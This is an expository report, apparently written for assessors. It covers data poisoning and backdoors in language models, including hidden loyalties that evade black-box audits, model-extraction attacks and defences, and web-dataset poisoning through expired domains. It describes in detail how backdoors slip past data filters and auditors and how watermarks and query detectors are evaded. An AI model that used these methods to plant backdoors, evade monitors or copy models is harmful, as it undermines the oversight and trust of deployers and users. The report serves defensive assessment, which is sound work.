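| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

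The 32-try figure is the right one for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. A single user who meets the ordinary trigger once faces about a 51% risk from the largest agent. If the inserted trigger had a 1.8% chance of working on every try, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts.

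Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command, and the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries when the researchers removed the trigger from the prompts. Poisoning hardly changed ordinary test scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% without poison. After all training, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right command in 11.5% of ordinary test cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

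### Comparing the two poison budgets

Hu and colleagues' main budget of 100 million tokens is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. They also tried much smaller amounts of poison. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study, so the same number of documents contained far less text. Each row below gives the result of a single training run, measured after all later training.

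| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Inserted | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Inserted | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Inserted | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Ordinary | 250 | 50,000 | 0% |
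| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Inserted | 50,000 | 10 million | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Inserted | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Inserted | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.1% |

With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues saw no successes in any model they tried. The fairer comparison by amount of text is 2,500 documents, which gave success rates between 0% and 1.4%. So roughly the amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters almost never produced a working command after later training. The results are compatible because Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to produce an exact command and survive three more stages of training. The ordinary trigger was far more effective, but they did not report a run that used it with 2,500 documents in the largest model.

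These single runs are noisy. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger one. The larger model was also trained on more clean text, so dilution might explain some of the gap, but chance could explain much of it. Even at the main budget, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

For some kinds of poison, the share of poisoned examples does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning sets to make a model favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. One possible reason is that this preference had no trigger, so clean examples could dilute it directly.

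An assessor should therefore not assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless, or that 250 are always enough for an attack to succeed. There is good evidence that a few hundred can be enough to implant a simple behaviour, and attackers can cheaply get that many pages into web datasets. Nobody has published how many it takes to implant a complex behaviour in a much larger model. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size when they held the amount of poison fixed. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested none above 4 billion parameters.

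### Searching the training data

Filtering the data is attractive because it can stop poison before anyone pays for a training run. Draganov and colleagues tested several filters on their poisoned datasets. In the main experiments, these datasets contained only poisoned examples, so a perfect filter would have flagged every example.

A language model acting as judge, with no information about the attack, flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of a clean set, so it flagged clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones. When told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, the judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies did no better, flagging 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples and 3.6% of the clean ones. Both filters can detect some poisoning, since their uninformed versions had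 caught every example of an older backdoor with a conspicuous trigger.

Removing the flagged examples made little difference. After the team removed a random tenth of the data for comparison, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's target for 33% to 80% of 50 questions about its favourites, depending on the target. After the team instead removed the examples flagged by the fully informed judge, the range was 22% to 66%. The examples looked harmless to the team, but it did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

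In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a monitor did better against cruder poison. The researchers fine-tuned models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician when a user already had such intentions, and to behave normally otherwise, so the training conversations included openly alarming text. They randomly sampled 100 conversations from each of three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary data and asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was.

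| Share of poison in the mixture | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

As the share of poison fell, the number of real finds fell too, but the number of false alarms stayed the same. At the screening firm, 100 planted CVs would be only 0.2% of the records. A random sample of 100 records would contain none of them about 82% of the time, so the firm would have to examine all 50,000. With two false alarms for every 90 or so clean records, as in this study, it would have to check roughly 1,000 clean CVs by hand. Planted CVs would also be much less obvious than incitement to violence, since one can be an ordinary good CV that mentions an obscure certificate.

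### Questioning the finished model

An assessor who can't see the training data may still be able to query the model. Lamerton and Roger tested how much an assessor can learn this way, using backdoored models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The backdoor worked in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met its condition. Their auditors had *black-box* access, meaning they could see only the model's outputs. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 answers per technique, or 150 per model at each level of prior knowledge.

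When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, none of the 150 answers from any model revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew the politician but not the kind of user, five to nine answers out of 150 (3.3% to 6%) revealed it. When the auditor knew both, and so was confirming a suspicion rather than searching, the rate rose to between 4.7% and 16.7%.

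These figures count only answers that a person checked. An automated judge first selected the answers, and about a third of its alarms across all the models were false. After the human check, the untrained models had no false alarms.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model, the auditor, holds long conversations with a suspect model and another judges the transcripts. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level of auditor knowledge. The trained models scored close to ordinary models until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, the comparison was difficult because people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but something that looked like it in 70% of those with the same model before training.

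Draganov and colleagues had more success with simple, direct questions. When the planted preference was always active, a judge flagged the model as suspicious in every evaluation that used direct questioning. The judge also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations, so a flag alone would be weak evidence of poisoning. Direct questioning worked substantially less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri's scores hardly separated poisoned models from the clean one in either case.

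In both studies, auditors were much more likely to find the backdoor if they already knew something about it, so a report on such a search should state what the auditors knew beforehand.

### Comparing a model with its base

A firm that fine-tunes a licensed model has the advantage of being able to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an auditing method based on this comparison. The attacker wants the model to insert a certain name, phrase or kind of item whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a verse. The task itself activates the behaviour, so the auditor has no special trigger phrase to find.

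The auditor starts with a list of candidate tasks, 141 in the main experiments, and needs outputs from both the fine-tuned model and the base model, including the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. The method first picks the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects 90 answers to each and looks for text that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. If any such text appears in at least 60% of the answers, the method reports poisoning.

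The team audited 108 poisoned versions each of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). Each training set contained 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method reported poisoning and named the right task for 56 of the Llama versions and 61 of the Qwen versions. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It was right about 45 of the 53 Llama versions in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models, and on one or two of a further 48.

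An alarm from this method is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a model is poisoned. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 100 has a working attack of this kind. At the measured rates, an audit of 10,000 models would correctly flag about 85 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 330 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. To check an alarm, an assessor can search the fine-tuning records for the suspicious text that the method reports.

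The list of tasks is a more serious limitation. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Testing every task on the list instead of the top three did not help, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Rewording the test instructions also reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks worked less often with the new wording.

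Access to the models' internals didn't always make the search easier. Comparing outputs put the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, while two methods that compared internal states did so for only 25 and 29. The internal comparisons succeeded for all 108 when the auditor also had a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, but an assessor will rarely have one. An earlier scanner that reconstructs hidden trigger phrases, which the team also tested, detected two of four models that had such phrases and none of 18 with task-level poison, so a tool built for one kind of attack may not find another.

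The screening firm would have to adapt the method, since its system produces scores and shortlists instead of text. It could compare how the two models treat different groups of applicants, but it would still have to think of the right group. More importantly, the comparison works only if the base model is clean. If the firm received a base model that already favoured the obscure certificate, both models would have the same bias and the comparison would not reveal it.

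### What 10,000 harmless answers prove

Suppose the firm tests its system on 10,000 CVs drawn at random from last year's applications, and a reliable check finds no wrongly favoured applicant. Let p be the true failure rate on CVs of this kind. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

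For n = 10,000 this is about 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A firm that handles 100,000 similar applications a year could still expect up to about 30 failures.

The bound holds only if the CVs are independent and similar to those the system will receive. Testing 1,000 CVs ten times each gives less evidence than testing 10,000 different ones. With the inserted trigger in the agent experiments, for example, most prompts never set off the backdoor in 32 tries, while a few did so repeatedly. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult when the planted behaviour is a slightly generous score for an applicant who looks plausible anyway.

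The bound does not cover a trigger that is missing from the sample. If one CV in a million names the obscure certificate, 99% of random samples of 10,000 will contain no such CV. It would still be true that the system fails on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary applications. But an applicant who knows about the certificate can add it to a CV, so its rarity in past applications does not protect the system.

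In the secret-loyalty audits, for example, none of the 150 answers was revealing, so the rate of revealing answers to questions like the auditors' has an upper bound of about 2%. The same models showed the planted behaviour in about 70% of conversations that met its condition. Both figures can be correct because they describe different conversations.

A much smaller test is informative once someone suspects a particular trigger. If the firm adds the certificate to 300 CVs from unqualified applicants and none of them reaches the shortlist, the upper bound on that trigger's success rate is about 1%. But the firm can't test every possible trigger this way. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a type of task.

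### What a poisoning resistance test can support

The firm can learn more by attacking its own training process than by asking a finished model more questions. An outside team could plant 20, 100 or 400 CVs in copies of the fine-tuning set, using a trigger it keeps secret. The firm would run its usual data checks, train a model on each copy and train some models on clean data for comparison. Its staff would then try to identify the models with a backdoor. Finally, the outside team would add its trigger to a few hundred new CVs and measure the attack success rate.

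If the backdoor works, the firm has strong evidence that its process is vulnerable to that attack at that budget. If it fails, the evidence of safety is weaker, because the testers may have designed the poison badly. Hu and colleagues tried two poison designs with the ordinary trigger and the same 100 million tokens. In their largest agents, the first succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the second on 3.2%. A firm that had tested only the second might have concluded that its process was fairly safe.

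The firm also needs to repeat the training, because chance affects whether a backdoor takes hold. If an attack fails in three independent training runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of taking hold in another run is 63%. The bound falls to 26% after ten failures and to just under 10% after 30. Testing each model on thousands of CVs doesn't lower these bounds, since all the answers from one model come from the same training run.

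The draft European standard has a clause on poisoning resistance testing but will probably leave these choices to the provider, so the firm's report has to state them. An assessor might accept a result such as "In 30 training runs, 100 planted CVs of two designs never raised the shortlisting rate of unqualified applicants by more than one percentage point." The report should also state how many planted CVs the data checks caught, how many clean ones they flagged, and what the staff knew when they searched. An assessor can then tell whether the firm's filters stopped the attack or it would have failed without them.

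The same experiment also makes a search of the deployed model more informative. If the firm's auditors found 18 of 20 planted backdoors and then found none in the deployed model, that is some evidence that the model has no backdoors of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds, and cryptographers have shown that some backdoors can evade any efficient search.

The firm can't run this test on the base model's pretraining, but the maker could, at least on a small scale. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 graphics processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours, which is affordable for a company that trains commercial models. Such an experiment could show whether the maker's filters and later training remove a known backdoor planted with a given amount of poisoned data, but not whether someone had already planted a different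 one in the model the firm licensed.

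## Experiments that copy models through their answers

Extraction experiments are easier to run than poisoning experiments because testers need only a customer's access. Researchers compare the copied model, called a surrogate, with the original on several measures, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on another.

### Ability, agreement and cost

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two goals an attacker can have: *accuracy*, meaning the copy does the task well, and *fidelity*, meaning it gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. A rival who wants a product to sell cares mostly about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone planning a further attack, such as an agency that wants a private copy of the screening system to test phrases for its CVs.

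Suppose a panel of experts has judged 1,000 applicants, and the firm's system decides 800 of them correctly. Surrogate A also decides 800 correctly but makes its 200 mistakes on different applicants, so it disagrees with the original on 400 applicants and agrees on 60%. Surrogate B agrees with the original on 950 applicants and repeats 190 of its 200 mistakes. It corrects the other 10 but adds 40 new ones, so it is right about 770 applicants. Surrogate B is therefore a much closer copy of the original, even though it is less accurate than A.

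Two unrelated systems that are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of applicants. The 60% agreement is therefore no sign of copying, but the 95% agreement would need an explanation.

The remaining measure is the attacker's effort, usually counted in queries. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) combines effort with fidelity by defining a (t, q) attack as one that produces, within q queries, a surrogate that agrees with the original on at least a share t of a set of test inputs. If the screening firm says that nobody can reach 85% agreement with 20,000 CVs, it is claiming that no (0.85, 20,000) attack exists. Attackers rarely get perfect agreement. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker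 had the original's training data and settings.

### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the width and final layer of commercial language models by exploiting how these models score possible next tokens. At each step, the final layer turns a list of h internal numbers, where h is the model's *width*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand and the vocabulary tens of thousands. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the scores contain no more independent information than the h numbers.

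A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens illustrates how a model's width can be found from its scores. Let its internal numbers be a and b, and its five scores be a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a. A prompt that gives a = 1 and b = 0 produces the scores (1, 0, 1, 1, 2), and one that gives a = 0 and b = 1 produces (0, 1, 1, −1, 0). Every later answer is a mixture of these two. If a = 3 and b = 2, the scores are (3, 2, 5, 1, 6), three times the first list plus twice the second. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore find the width by counting how many answers it takes before every new one is a mixture of earlier ones. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model of width 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048. A related calculation gives the final layer's weights, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the answers.

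Commercial services did not return every token's score, but some returned the scores of the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Users could combine these features to recover the full list. With OpenAI's permission, the team found the widths of two small models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and extracted their full final layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting those models' final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same leak independently.

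OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical harm from that layer being copied. Still, the leak came from two convenient interface features, so an assessor should ask for a new extraction test whenever an operator adds such a feature.

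### Six attacks under the same conditions

Researchers have usually tested each attack with its own models, questions and budget, so the results are hard to compare. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) benchmarks six attacks and ten defences under common conditions, with an attacker who sees only text. In the comparison of attacks, the original was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. Most attacks drew their questions from a shared pool, 80% of it from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public test collections. One attack, QEDKS, instead used templates and follow-ups to expand three starting questions into 1,000.

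The table gives the results after 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Similarity is the BERTScore, which compares the surrogate's answers to 3,000 new prompts with the original's in wording and meaning. On the scale used here, unrelated texts score around zero and identical ones score 1.

| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | Similarity |
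|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The original's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | The bare answer, cut out of each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | Comparisons between the original's answers and its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| SODA | Preferring the original's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| GAD | Fooling a judge that tries to tell the two models apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | The original's answers to generated questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |

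Model Leeching and QEDKS show the same pattern as the two invented surrogates. Model Leeching's surrogate did slightly better on the tests but wrote nothing like the original, probably because its training data kept only the answer. GAD's surrogate had the best arithmetic score of the six, 86%, but 56% of the four-word sequences in its open-ended answers were repeats.

Liu and colleagues do not report the 8-billion-parameter model's score before it had seen any of the original's answers, so we cannot tell how much of the 61% came from those answers. The results at other budgets suggest that it may not have been much.

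| Attack | Accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Similarity with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.343, 0.337, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.344, 0.338, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.337, 0.073, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.350, 0.349, 0.350 |

A surrogate that scores as well after training on 100 answers as after 10,000 probably had most of its ability at the start. Ability is also weak evidence of copying because a stronger original doesn't always produce a stronger surrogate. *OpenThoughts* (2025) trained student models on the answers of several models, and the best students were those trained on answers from QwQ-32B, although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on average.

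Before sending the first CV, the screening firm's testers should record how often the surrogate agrees with the firm's system. If a rival's copy of the same licensed base model already agrees on 74% of applicants, and training it on the system's answers to 20,000 CVs raises that to 82%, the attack has raised agreement by eight percentage points.

### Preventing, detecting and proving

The ten defences in the benchmark serve three purposes, and an assessor who reads only "protected against extraction" can't tell which one applies. Three defences alter the answers to *prevent* anyone from training a good surrogate on them. Three watch the queries to *detect* an attempt while the operator can still close the account. The last four help an owner *prove* where an existing copy came from. Three of these put a hidden mark in the answers, and the other queries the suspect model.

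Marking a model's answers may help prove that someone copied it, but does not necessarily make the copy less useful. Training on marked answers changed the surrogates' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and more often raised it than lowered it. A firm that marks its answers might win a lawsuit, and the prospect of one might deter a rival, but the copy would work just as well.

Liu and colleagues tested the defences at 1,000 queries only, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the original and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point for the surrogates.

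### Detecting suspicious queries

The most promising detector in the benchmark, MMD, looks at queries in batches. It converts each query to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and raises an alarm if the batch as a whole differs too much from past honest traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) had reported that, with batches of 1,500 queries, MMD caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. It also caught 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries came from the attacker.

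In the later benchmark, with batches of 50, MMD's performance depended on the attack. MMD and another detector, SEAT, flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS's generated questions. Of the 20 batches from SeqKD, which uses natural-looking questions from the shared pool, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. A third detector, PRADA, flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches, and one of the four honest batches.

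Smaller batches make any difference harder to see, and the natural questions gave the detectors less to find. The benchmark changed batch size and question type at once, so it does not show which mattered more. It is also weak evidence about false alarms, because a detector that flags none of four honest batches could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 53%, the 95% upper bound for a test with no failures.

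A rival of the screening firm could query its system with real applicants' CVs, which would look much more like SeqKD's questions than QEDKS's. Even a much better detector could not rule out this kind of copying, because monitoring queries has proven limits.

### Altering answers to spoil them as training material

An operator can change its model's answers so that people can still use them but a surrogate learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the model towards words that should make a surrogate worse. DOGe retrains the original model's last layer for the same purpose. Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy with and without these defences.

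| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest effect was a fall of 3.5 percentage points, for ADS against QEDKS. In two of the nine cases, the surrogate did slightly better with the defence than without it. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

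Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, found much the same when testing nine versions of simpler defences with 10,000 questions. Rewording the answers did not hurt the surrogate, and replacing 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones barely changed its scores in maths and programming. Only removing the reasoning from the answers had a large effect, cutting the surrogate's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it did not change its programming score. If the screening firm removed the reasoning, its recruiters would lose the explanations they need, while a surrogate that only has to pick the same applicants could still learn from the decisions.

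Jiang's attacker asks each question once and trains on the answers. Most tests of these defences assume the same, but real attackers can do better. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let the surrogate concentrate on the altered answers it learned most from. With no extra queries, it was about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than a surrogate that treated all the answers alike. They also found that surrogates could learn from the summaries of reasoning that some providers show in place of the full text.

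Libon and colleagues retested ADS, a defence that alters a model's answers and had originally appeared to cut a surrogate's accuracy by about 40%. Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the loss. At the three weakest of the five settings tested, surrogates trained with twice as many queries did almost as well as those trained on unaltered answers. Limiting queries would not easily solve this, because ADS also makes the service less accurate. Honest customers have to ask again when they get a wrong answer, and an attacker doesn't need many more queries than they do. ADS did even worse when users could supply the opening of the model's answer, a feature that some services offer and that Anthropic has removed from its newer models.

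Libon and colleagues conclude that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies the number of queries, the number of distinct questions and the features of the interface, and they warn that auditors could otherwise be falsely reassured. New defences keep appearing. One, described in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026), corrupts the style of the answers, and rewording them with an older paraphrasing program did not undo the damage. An assessor should still ask whether the defence holds against a stronger program and a larger budget.

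### Marking answers so that a copy can be recognised

A hidden mark is a statistical preference. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A surrogate trained on the answers may pick up the same preference. The owner, who has the key, then checks how often a suspect model chooses green tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a bound on how likely the result would be by chance. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and the suspect chooses green tokens in a share g of n independent tests, with g larger than γ, the probability is at most

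p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model chooses green 52% of the time. With 1,000 tests, p is e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 tests, it is e^(−8), or about 0.0003. A weak preference can therefore be convincing if the owner can query the suspect model enough times, but the surrogate must have learned the preference.

Xu and colleagues' own method, ADFP, favours the green tokens that a surrogate is most likely to learn. In their experiments on maths problems, p was 0.01 with ADFP and 0.09 with an ordinary mark that reduced accuracy by the same amount. In the benchmark, however, the surrogates from SeqKD and SODA showed no trace of ADFP's mark, and p for QEDKS was about 0.88.

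The benchmark's results for a mark called Radioactivity are more worrying, because they could lead to a false accusation. For the QEDKS surrogate trained on marked answers, p was about 0.00000003, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but p was practically the same for the one trained on unmarked answers. An owner who tested only the suspect model would have been very confident in an accusation that rested on something other than the mark. The third mark, GINSEW, also gave its clearest signal for QEDKS, but the unmarked SODA surrogate scored higher than the marked QEDKS one. Before relying on any mark, an assessor should check how it scores on models that never saw the marked answers, including models trained in the same way as the suspect.

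Surrogates may inherit marks more strongly when the attacker collects more answers. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on 200,000 marked answers, 200 times as many as in the benchmark, and found that the surrogates inherited some marks very strongly. Rewording the answers before training weakened or removed the marks. When Liu and colleagues tested rewording, it moved the Radioactivity score back towards that of an unmarked surrogate, but the mark had not been convincingly detectable even without rewording. Rewording also made the surrogates much less similar to the original, so attackers who use it to remove marks may get a worse copy.

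### Testing a suspect model for descent

An owner who never marked any answers can still check whether a suspect model answers questions the way the original does. DuFFin, the benchmark's example of this method, uses 508 multiple-choice questions. The three surrogates matched the original's answers on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Four models that had not been trained on the original's answers matched them on 28%, 36%, 55% and 70%.

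The test thus ranked a surrogate above one of these other models in only 2 of the 12 possible pairs, while guessing would average 6. With so few models this could be bad luck, since guessing would do this badly about 11% of the time. The model with 70% agreement is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same family as the original. Such a test would be especially risky for the screening firm, because an honest competitor that licenses the same base model might well agree with the firm's system more often than a thief who started from a different one.

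### From 10,000 queries to millions

Liu and colleagues tested none of the benchmark's defences at 10,000 queries. They used that budget only for four attacks on an undefended model. Three of the four surrogates were less accurate after 10,000 queries than after 100, which means that those attacks used their answers badly. The decline isn't reassuring, because more answers can't make the best possible attack weaker: an attacker can always train on the best 100 and discard the rest. The researchers did not adjust the main training settings to the budget, which may partly explain the decline. SeqKD's surrogate had also become very repetitive by 10,000 queries.

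Other experiments found that surrogates usually improve with more answers. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports steady improvement as the number of training answers grows, even when the researchers picked them at random. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), surrogates generally improved between 1,250 and 5,000 examples, though on one of four tests they peaked at 2,500. Some attacks may reveal nothing until they make enough queries. Finding the width of OpenAI's smallest model took up to 2 million queries but cost only a dollar. A test that stopped at 10,000 queries might have found no leak.

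Passing a test at 10,000 queries is therefore evidence of resistance to attackers whom the operator can limit to about 10,000 queries. Some of the campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 used millions, and the result is almost no evidence that the system can prevent copying at that scale. Detecting the copying or proving it afterward could be easier in a larger campaign, because a monitor has more traffic to examine and a surrogate has more marked answers to learn from.

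The screening firm would learn more by testing at several query budgets than at one. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the firm's system on 74% of applicants before any queries, 77% after 1,000 CVs, 80% after 5,000 and 82% after 20,000. The firm could then report that its testers did not reach 85% agreement after submitting 20,000 CVs, and name the attacks they tried. But agreement was still rising when they stopped, so the firm could not conclude that a client who submitted 200,000 would also fall short of 85%.

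## Records and cryptographic proofs of what a model was trained on

The screening firm can read its own 50,000 CVs, but for information about the base model's training data it depends on what the maker recorded, published or can prove. Parts of that data may no longer exist in the form used for training.

### Why nobody can audit some training data

Size is the most familiar reason. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and other tampering, consider a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. Only automatic filters could check it all, and they would need to be extraordinarily accurate. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get through and the filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which Banerjee and Aarne put at about 0.0003% of the corpus. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean text would discard 100 billion tokens. This calculation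 also favours the defender, because it assumes that the filter can recognise the poison at all, and filters have failed even when researchers gave them a description of how an attack worked.

Licences and secrecy make other data inaccessible. Maintainers of large image datasets often publish web addresses instead of images because hosting the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Model makers treat their choice of data as a trade secret, and they buy some of the data from vendors. Banerjee and Aarne found no settled way for a vendor to assure a buyer that nobody has tampered with the data.

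A base model may also have learned from *synthetic data*, meaning text that another model wrote. A model trained on such data can acquire a trait of the model that wrote the data, even if the data has nothing to do with the trait. This effect, called *subliminal learning*, occurs only if both models derive from the same base model. An auditor could read every example and find nothing wrong, so it is more useful to know which model wrote the data. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record this for each sample.

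"We could not audit the data" can mean that the data still exists but wasn't inspected, or that it no longer exists. If it exists, someone with enough money and permission could inspect it. For example, the base model's maker could let an auditor search the corpus on the maker's own computers. If nobody kept a copy and the web pages have changed, the data can't be recovered, and the assessor has to rely on tests of the model or ask the firm to choose a different model. An assessor should find out which situation applies before accepting the statement.

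### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit such changes. When a domain on a dataset's list of addresses expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

The team priced the expired domains in ten datasets. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. The team then tested the attack by replacing images in a private copy of the dataset. With 1,000 images replaced, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought some of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they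 could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

Datasets that store copies can instead be poisoned just before the copy is made. Wikipedia released snapshots of its English edition twice a month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could vandalise an article shortly before it was copied. Editors would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the vandalised version permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, without accounting for bans or limits on editing.

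Hashes solve the problem of expired domains. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the downloader discards any file that no longer matches. This fully protects images that were clean when the maintainer hashed them, but it also discards many usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing or re-encoding alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A hash that ignores small changes would save many of the rest, but attackers can design images to fool it.

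Wikipedia editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so holding back a snapshot for a day could allow it to include most of their repairs.

The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added hash checking to the most popular download tool. The check is optional, so an assessor should ask whether the developer turned it on. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. General web crawls such as Common Crawl have no trusted original for comparison, so hashing cannot help with pages that were already poisoned when they were crawled. In later experiments, researchers planted backdoors in language models using less than 0.01% of the training data.

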